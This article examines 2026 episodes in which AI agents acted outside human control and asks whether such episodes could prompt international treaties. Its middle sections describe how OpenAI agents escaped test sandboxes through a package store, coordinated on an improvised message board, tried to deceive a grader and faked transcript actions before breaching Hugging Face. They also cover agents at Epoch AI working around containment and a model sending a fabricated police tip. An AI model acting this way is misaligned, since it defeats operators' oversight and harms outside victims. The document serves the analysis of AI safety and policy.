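# Loss-of-control episodes by autonomous AI systems as triggers for international treaties

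## What counts as a loss-of-control episode and what counts as a treaty trigger

A loss-of-control episode is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts, even briefly, outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. Researchers had long warned of such events, and several came to light in the summer of 2026. The best known involved AI agents, systems that use tools to take series of actions, such as running code or using the internet, with little human input. Agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. People stopped them, and the damage was limited. Within weeks, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, the developers Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their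 models had also broken out of tests.

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face episode a "warning shot" for the world, and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* traces that phrase through the later debate. Because the danger crosses borders, one obvious response is an agreement between states. People disagree about whether an episode that ended with little harm can bring states to one, partly because they count different things as loss of control and governments call many different things agreements.

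### Three definitions

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems "operate in ways not intended by developers or users and outside human control". Under this definition, a rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event, and the term implies neither malice nor consciousness.

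Vermeer's definition has two conditions, and an event can meet either one without the other. A chatbot that invents a court case behaves as nobody intended, but its user can still end the session. A drone that loses its radio link and flies its programmed route home is beyond its pilot's control but behaves as its makers intended. The Indian Express draws a roughly matching distinction in safety research between alignment, which tries to make a system pursue objectives as its developers meant them, and control, which relies on constraints from outside the system. Vermeer set no minimum harm or duration and expected such events to vary widely in severity, though his paper deals only with an AI that threatens imminent catastrophe and has spread, or is likely to spread, around the globe.

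*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Their definition describes an ongoing condition rather than an event. The panel pointed out about the Hugging Face breach that one successful shutdown does not establish reliable control. One failure also does not establish that control is permanently lost. The panel accordingly wrote of risk factors that had come together. Its summary of the underlying brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, called the breach a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control and gave no probability or date for a severe case.

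Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, pointing to the part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure that the agents had taken over. Russell and the panel disagree less than they seem to, because he is counting events, and a temporary loss of control can occur without the condition the panel describes.

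The third definition comes from three American agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA). On 16 October 2026 they published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but this does not mean that the system is more intelligent than people. Federal bodies now use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order required it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

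The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces a definition under which a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These are the measures the operator uses to define the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. NIST's glossary uses *security incident* for occurrences that jeopardise an information system or the information in it. The system is the target in such incidents, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of physical machinery.

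RAND has no single definition of loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published earlier in the same year as Vermeer's paper, limits the term to failures of oversight that lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". That definition would exclude many of the events of 2026, and with them the question of whether a small episode can have a large political effect. Vermeer's definition includes those events, so it suits the question better.

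### Hard cases

An Australian man reportedly used an AI agent in 2026 to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. According to Anadolu, the agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym permitted and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man had not asked for the hacking, so Vermeer's first condition holds. The second is less clear, because he could presumably have switched the agent off if he had been watching. The case counts if "outside human control" means that nobody was directing or checking the agent, but not if it means that nobody could have regained control. A definition that includes lapses "for however short a time" requires the first reading, so an agent that breaks rules unsupervised is in a loss-of-control episode even though a person gave it its goal.

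John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that researchers would call this an alignment problem, and he warned against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". His warning counts against using the term in its science-fiction sense, in which a system permanently outgrows human control. It counts less strongly against a definition that requires only a lapse in control, but it does support the view that an incident as minor as a stolen place in a gym class doesn't justify a treaty.

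An attack that a human orders is easier to classify. When someone tells an AI system to break into a hospital's computers and it does so, the user intended the result and nobody has lost control. The American agencies also treat as instructed any action that results from prompt injection (commands that an attacker hides in text the agent will read) or from a model in which someone has planted a backdoor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by another security vendor, raises the practical objection that investigators usually do not know the intent behind an incident while it is under way. They have an account, its permissions and a log of actions. Both arguments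 come from security vendors, but the second is hard to dismiss, and it matters between states because a government whose systems an agent has entered may be unable at first to tell an accident from an attack by a rival.

An agent can also go beyond its orders. If a criminal sends an agent to attack one company and it then attacks a second that he neither named nor wanted attacked, the first attack is misuse and the second is a loss-of-control episode.

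A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Someone who releases an ordinary worm may well lose control over where it goes, but no AI system is acting, so the event is at most a precedent. A worm built around an AI model that picks its own targets is harder to classify. The person who released it wanted it to spread, so it doesn't meet Vermeer's first condition or the American definition until it does something that person did not want. The UN panel's definition has no clause about who caused the event, so it covers the worm if nobody can reliably stop it.

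Finally, suppose an agent leaves its sandbox (the isolated computing environment where it is being tested), does no harm, and goes unnoticed for a week. Vermeer's definition covers this case, and so does the agencies' definition if the breach was significant. Somani and colleagues would count it only if the escape could have led to catastrophe. The panel's test gives no firm answer, because nobody could stop the agent before noticing it, but they might have stopped it within minutes afterwards. TechRadar cites a longer delay reported by Anthropic, whose model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026 that went undetected for 72 days. An unnoticed episode can have no political effect, so the date that matters for a treaty is the date of disclosure.

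Some events stop short of an episode. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but Hindustan Times reported that the agent never ran them. This seems to fit the agencies' second new term, "SI control near-miss", which means an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The count changes a good deal depending on where people draw these lines. The Mitiga executive estimates that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and that the true number is more than 80.

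### How an episode ends, and where the AI is when it ends

A contained episode is one that people stopped before it caused serious or lasting harm. A partly damaging episode caused real but limited and recoverable harm before somebody stopped it, such as stolen passwords that their owners can replace or a two-day service outage. In an uncontained episode, the system is still running and nobody can stop it, or it has done serious, irreversible harm. Choosing between these categories takes judgment, and an episode's category can change later if investigators find damage they had missed.

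"Contained" and "near miss" are easy to confuse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity task with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. The institute found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, treats the event as a near miss because nobody was harmed. Under the American definition it looks more like an incident, because the agents crossed the limits of their task. The article also cites the OECD, which reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. A contained episode can therefore be an incident under the American definition but only a hazard under the OECD's, which makes it harder for governments to judge how serious it is.

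Escape should also be distinguished from self-propagation. When an agent escapes a sandbox, it acts on computers outside it, but the model's weights, the large file of numbers that make up the model, can stay on the developer's machines. If they do, the developer can end the episode by switching those machines off. In self-propagation, a program or AI system copies itself to other machines without human involvement. Each copy must then be shut down separately, perhaps in a country whose government does not want to help. The American agencies advise operators to watch closely any channel through which someone or something could copy the weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

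In a middle case, an agent leaves behind software but not a copy of itself. The victims that TechRadar lists for 2026 include a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package. The package's spread is not evidence that the model also spread. The American entrepreneur Andrew Yang has said that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack left self-replicating code on public forums, but Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes this claim as unconfirmed. Even if Yang is right, such code would be closer to an ordinary worm than to a self-copying AI, unless it carried the model's weights.

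### What makes an agreement binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. A document's status depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers were a binding agreement, although one signatory protested that he had never meant to conclude one. For most large treaties, governments sign first and each state then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. Ratification can take years, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

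A treaty is binding, but unlike domestic law, it has no police force to enforce it. An injured state can protest, demand reparation, suspend its own obligations after a serious breach, or go to court if the other side has accepted the court's jurisdiction. A breach is still a legal wrong, and a new government inherits the obligation.

A political commitment is a declaration or understanding that creates no legal obligation. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for security and human rights in Europe. Its signatories deliberately kept it from being a treaty, but it still had great influence. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. That statement sets an aim, but it does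 not specify what a government must do or give other governments a legal claim if it does nothing.

A hotline is a piece of equipment and a habit of using it, and it can rest on either a binding or a non-binding agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs through a 1963 memorandum that provided for a communications link and limited no weapons. An incident channel, a standing line on which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, could be similar. The agreement might bind governments to maintain the line without setting any rules for the AI systems on either side. A binding agreement may therefore require little, and a treaty that only requires states to report episodes achieves much less than one that limits what their companies may build.

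### Triggers and deeper causes

A treaty trigger is an event without which states would not have concluded a binding agreement, or would have concluded it later. Deeper causes are the conditions that make an agreement desirable and possible over many years. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union was a trigger. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later, on 26 September. The deeper causes were that reactors stood near borders, fallout crosses borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on reporting in 1985. Without the accident, the guidelines might have stayed voluntary for a long time. Because Chernobyl was an uncontained disaster, it is not evidence that a contained episode would also trigger a treaty.

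Calling an episode a treaty trigger is a claim about what would have happened without it, which the order of events alone cannot prove. Better evidence is how far negotiations had got beforehand, whether their pace or content changed afterward, and whether a government that had been blocking an agreement dropped its opposition. The many disclosures of 2026 complicate this because a treaty might result from several episodes together, with no single one being decisive.

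### The argument in six premises

The claim that a contained or partly damaging episode can act as a treaty trigger depends on six premises.

1. Officials and the public believe the report that an AI system acted outside human control.
2. The episode alarms them even though people stopped it.
3. Nobody succeeds in closing the matter with a fixable-bug explanation, an account that gives the episode a local cause and a named repair.
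4. Officials see a shared threat, meaning a danger that they believe their own state and its rivals face together and cannot turn against each other.
5. Officials conclude that they need one another to stop the next episode.
6. Governments turn the alarm into binding law before attention fades.

Neighbouring premises can look alike, but one can hold while the next fails. If people are alarmed by a break-in but relax when the developer announces a repair, the second premise holds and the third fails. If two governments agree that rogue AI endangers them both but each decides to police its own laboratories, the fourth premise holds and the fifth fails.

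This route to a treaty requires all six premises to hold, so the argument is weaker than any single premise suggests. The chance that they all hold is the product of six chances, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. If each chance is 90 per cent, the product is about 53 per cent; at 80 per cent it is about 26 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is below 5 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. They also apply to only one episode. Ten independent episodes with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one led to a treaty. Real episodes are not independent, and it is hard to say whether that raises or lowers the chance, because by the tenth escape the public may be readier to believe it or may have stopped paying attention.

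States also reach treaties in other ways. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed one there, and no accident in orbit prompted it. An uncontained AI disaster would make the second premise irrelevant. Two leading powers might also make a deal on AI for reasons of cost or military advantage and cite a recent episode mainly to win domestic support. The trigger argument therefore fails if a premise is false, but states might still sign an AI treaty. A treaty signed after an episode would not by itself prove the argument right.

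## The episodes of 2026: what the agents did and how they were stopped

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of the 2026 episodes, because the victim, the developer and outside researchers all published accounts of it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind the attack and published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, presents findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

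Some of these accounts are more independent than others. Hugging Face and OpenAI each described their own conduct. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from cuts they had marked. The volume of material was a bigger problem. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught those agents making errors and could not rule out that some had misled them, so their figures are best read as estimates.

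### The test and the warning signs

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents.

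Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Nobody had planned this, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. Agents trained to keep going tended to look for another way to pass when they could not do a task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents later discussed with one another.

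The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software from a shared package store, which OpenAI hosted itself using a product called Artifactory. The agents came to use this store both to get out of the sandboxes and to make contact with each other.

Trouble with the store began two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent in training needed files it could not reach for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get to the internet through the store and failed. Four days later another agent left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the note-passing and the forbidden access. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff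 on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, started a clean copy and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the note-passing meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this history that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had acted on some of them, but treated them as problems with one piece of software.

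### The escape and the message board

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with its own task. The repair held for about a day before agents reached the public internet again on 8 July. Over the following day they did so through a second, previously unknown flaw in the store.

Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents would see them, so it asked for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages in the same way, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were all separate runs of two models, and they were a small minority of the runs OpenAI had started.

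Most of the messages concerned cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have produced the right answer without hacking anything. They held back because of something they had read in the research paper describing ExploitGym. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this grader, but OpenAI had built no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could have had perfect scores simply by submitting the flags.

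The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It directed others to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter transcripts and interfere with the grading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

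In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents faked actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and wherever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader rather than people. The same technique could still have misled a human investigator.

OpenAI called the episode the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues agreed that the group did things that even a single agent running for a long time probably could not have done, such as learning about the grader from agents that had already finished. Wijk and colleagues were less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents sometimes came into conflict, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to beat the test.

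### The break-in

Agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts datasets related to the tests they were taking. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server return files. These included credentials for the company's internal systems. That afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

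An old mistake at Hugging Face made the intrusion easier. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, identifies one stolen credential that gave access to several groups of servers at once because its account had far too many rights. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, 44 per cent of which took place on 11 July.

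About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90 per cent took part. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the others.

The published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the models had been trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Their explanation is better because the agents could already generate the flags, and many had decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't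 trying to break things".

Published dates for the start of the episode range from 26 June to 11 July because they refer to different events. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package store, and OpenAI chose that date as the start of the period that outside researchers could examine. The test runs that led to the attack began on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July. The first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still escaping and setting up a base on another company's servers. They first got into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's record ends on the afternoon of 13 July and so covers four and a half days. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* also quotes the company's description of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure".

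### Who noticed, and what ended it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several of them. Detection took longer than it should have. According to noze, several layers of security had produced warnings during the attack, but nothing had combined them or given them enough priority. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

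Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them from processing the malicious code. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines. They also reported the attack to law enforcement. When they told the public on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, they did not know which model it used or who was running it.

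OpenAI took longer to realise that it was responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July about a separate problem, agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, led it to the truth. Some of these agents ran on a third model and had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as how OpenAI discovered its responsibility.

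OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the escape and six days after Hugging Face's lockout. In its July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is fair for the intrusion into OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had already found and ended the attack on its own.

The attack may have ended partly by chance. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The researchers suspect some outside process killed them but do not know what it was. The remaining agents kept going for another day and a half. In the examples the researchers reproduce, agents that lost their access decided to wait or reported the loss to the board. One considered getting a new credential but waited instead.

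OpenAI's own shutdown took longer. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut the sandboxes' outgoing connections. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but it found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. The agents never prevented OpenAI from switching them off, because they were running on its computers throughout. The company was slow because it did not recognise what was happening and then lacked a full list of what was running.

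### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected credentials for many of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, which never reached a released product. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security technologist Schneier (2026), reproduces Hugging Face's finding on customers: the agents had reached five datasets, apparently all connected with hacking tests, and some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software.

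According to OpenAI, agents also used exposed credentials to enter other people's accounts on four other services, one account on each. They relayed traffic through one account, stored files in another, and only read from the other two.

The episode was partly damaging rather than contained. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it cannot undo the copying of private data, some of which agents placed in public datasets. The damage figures come from the two companies involved. Noze noted in its summary that nobody independent had confirmed Hugging Face's findings. Later work by Wijk and colleagues did not confirm them either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in.

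Noze also describes a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of Hugging Face's machines. This appears to mean small control programs that restarted when something stopped them, rather than an AI copying itself. OpenAI describes one such program as a script that checked every five seconds for new orders, which came from agents in OpenAI's own sandboxes.

### Other episodes

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names two of the models as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5; the third was an internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 systems ran it. These seem to be the security vendor and 14 other systems on TechRadar's list of victims. Anthropic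 attributed the breaches to failures in its test environment (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*).

The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police was a different kind of episode, because the agent did not need to break into anything to involve a public authority. The tip was discovered only around 28 September.

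Meta's agents also left a test environment and reached a real organisation's systems. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five such cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and dates them to July and August. Those dates fit the disclosures better than the events, since Anthropic's tests went back to April.

The UK AI Security Institute's test differs from these because a government body ran it and the agents could reach the internet without escaping. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across the 10 runs that went wrong. Some safeguards were off, so the rate of about 8 per cent is a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour at OpenAI was not unique to one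 model.

The best-described case after the summer involves Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru, 2026) relays a 16 November report by the security news site BleepingComputer. A research company called Trajectory Labs wanted to see what agents do with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

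On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private grading records. Epoch noticed and set up a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff, and a dummy access point to see what they would do. In three hours Epoch logged 36,411 requests to the dummy, 487 messages, and more than 200 attempts to reach the grading records. Some agents posed as members of an organisation's staff.

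The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked that route, agents tried others, including outside services. The agents that lost access at Hugging Face mostly waited, so this episode is stronger evidence that an agent may work around an attempt to contain it. The evidence is also less certain, because the account is second-hand, Epoch could not confirm which models were involved, and the agents had been ordered never to give up, which invites this kind of persistence. The agents at OpenAI had no such order, but they had been trained to persist and given tasks that nobody could complete.

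### The episodes compared

The table covers the better-known cases. The Mitiga executive's estimate implies that there are many smaller ones. Dashes stand for unknowns.

| Episode | Who detected or disclosed it | After how long | What stopped it | Harm | Borders crossed | Did the AI copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Within two and a half days of entry; 11 days from escape to OpenAI's alert | An unexplained mass stop, Hugging Face's lockout, then OpenAI's shutdown | Stolen credentials, private code and test data | Both companies are based in the US | No; agents left control programs |
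| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed it | At least three months for the earliest test | – | Three breaches; 15 systems ran a malicious package | – | None confirmed; the package spread |
| Anthropic model's false police tip, 18 July | – | 72 days | – | A fabricated report to police | No: a US company's model and a US police force | None confirmed |
| Meta agents, disclosed in summer | Meta disclosed it | – | – | Access to an outside organisation's systems | – | None confirmed |
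| UK AI Security Institute test, July | The institute disclosed it | – | – | None found | – | None confirmed |
| Agents at Epoch AI, reportedly Gemini, 20 October | Epoch AI detected it | While it was under way | Blocks on access, which some agents tried to get round | Heavy probing of a live website | – | None confirmed |

In the two cases where detection is best documented, the target noticed the agents before the operator understood what its agents were doing. Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret. When no victim notices what an agent has done, the developer largely decides whether and when anyone else finds out.

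The break-in at Hugging Face also left the American authorities with a dispute between two companies based in the United States. Schneier thought a technically identical break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

By 4 December 2026, nobody had reported a death from any of these episodes or confirmed that an AI system was surviving on its own beyond its developer's reach. Agents did leave things behind, including stored keys that let a different model back into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but that model was also running on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

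## Science-fiction imagery and whether reports of escaped AI are believed

In the Hugging Face break-in, software agents escaped a test, met on an improvised message board and attacked a company together, which sounds like the plot of a film. The resemblance matters because the first premise of the trigger argument is that officials and the public believe such a report. Most people had seen escaped AI in films long before they read about it in the news. In the backstory of *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer turns on humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines hold people captive in a simulated world.

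This familiarity could make a true report harder or easier to believe. Under what can be called the dismissal hypothesis, the report sounds like a film plot, so people laugh at it or assume that a journalist has exaggerated. Under the familiarity hypothesis, films have already taught people what it would mean for a machine to escape human control, so they understand the report quickly and believe it more readily. Both could hold for the same person, since someone can understand a report without believing it.

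People can also believe only part of a report. The news of July 2026 contained at least three claims: someone had broken into Hugging Face, AI agents had done it without being told to, and worse might follow. The first premise depends on people believing the first two claims. Whether they expect worse has more to do with alarm.

### What surveys and interviews have found

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the influence of films on opinion in a study published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the name scares people with images from films. Young and Carpenter tested whether the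 name changed people's answers. They also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got these questions after the ones about weapons, and the other half got them first, so they had films on their minds when they gave their opinions.

Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter concluded that killer-robot stories affect fans and hardly anyone else. The cause is uncertain even for fans, since people who already distrust machines may watch more films about them. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

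Carpenter had reported a similar result on a political science blog. Support for a campaign against the weapons stayed the same whether the survey used the name "killer robots" or a neutral description, though she thought the name affected media coverage of the campaign. If the same is true of "rogue AI", the phrase may help an episode get into the news without much changing what readers think of it.

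In a larger and more recent study of AI in general, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three survey experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others dealt with its present harms or its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained just as worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. This is evidence against a strong version of the dismissal hypothesis, in which people immediately reject any dramatic claim about AI.

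The public was also uneasy about AI well before 2026. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the UK population for *"Scary Robots"* (2019), asking about eight common stories of what AI will do, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two of the stories, that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, caused more excitement than worry. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, which suggests that many people would picture an escaped AI as a machine with a body rather than an agent running on rented servers.

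The best evidence for the dismissal hypothesis comes from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or technology (*Envisioning AI futures*, 2026). Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what the student really expected to happen.

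Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. About a third used a film as shorthand, answering "Like the Matrix!" and assuming the interviewer would know what they meant. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." These answers fit the familiarity hypothesis, at least as an account of how people picture AI.

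Only two of the students thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films exaggerated something true, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. They did not test this, since they never gave the students a true report to judge, and a sample of 60 students in one city does not represent the public. For a treaty, the perceived distance in time may matter more than disbelief, because people who think a danger is real but a century away have little reason to want their government to negotiate about it now.

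A dated event with a named victim should make that distance harder to maintain. The students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 already relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. Some thought that fluent chatbots made the films seem more plausible, while others thought that using chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were.

None of these studies tested whether people believe a true report of an escaped AI. A simple experiment could give half the participants an accurate account of the Hugging Face break-in in film language such as "rogue" and "escaped", give the other half the same facts in plain technical language, and ask both groups whether the break-in happened. The existing results suggest that the wording would make little difference to most people.

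### WarGames and the directive of 1984

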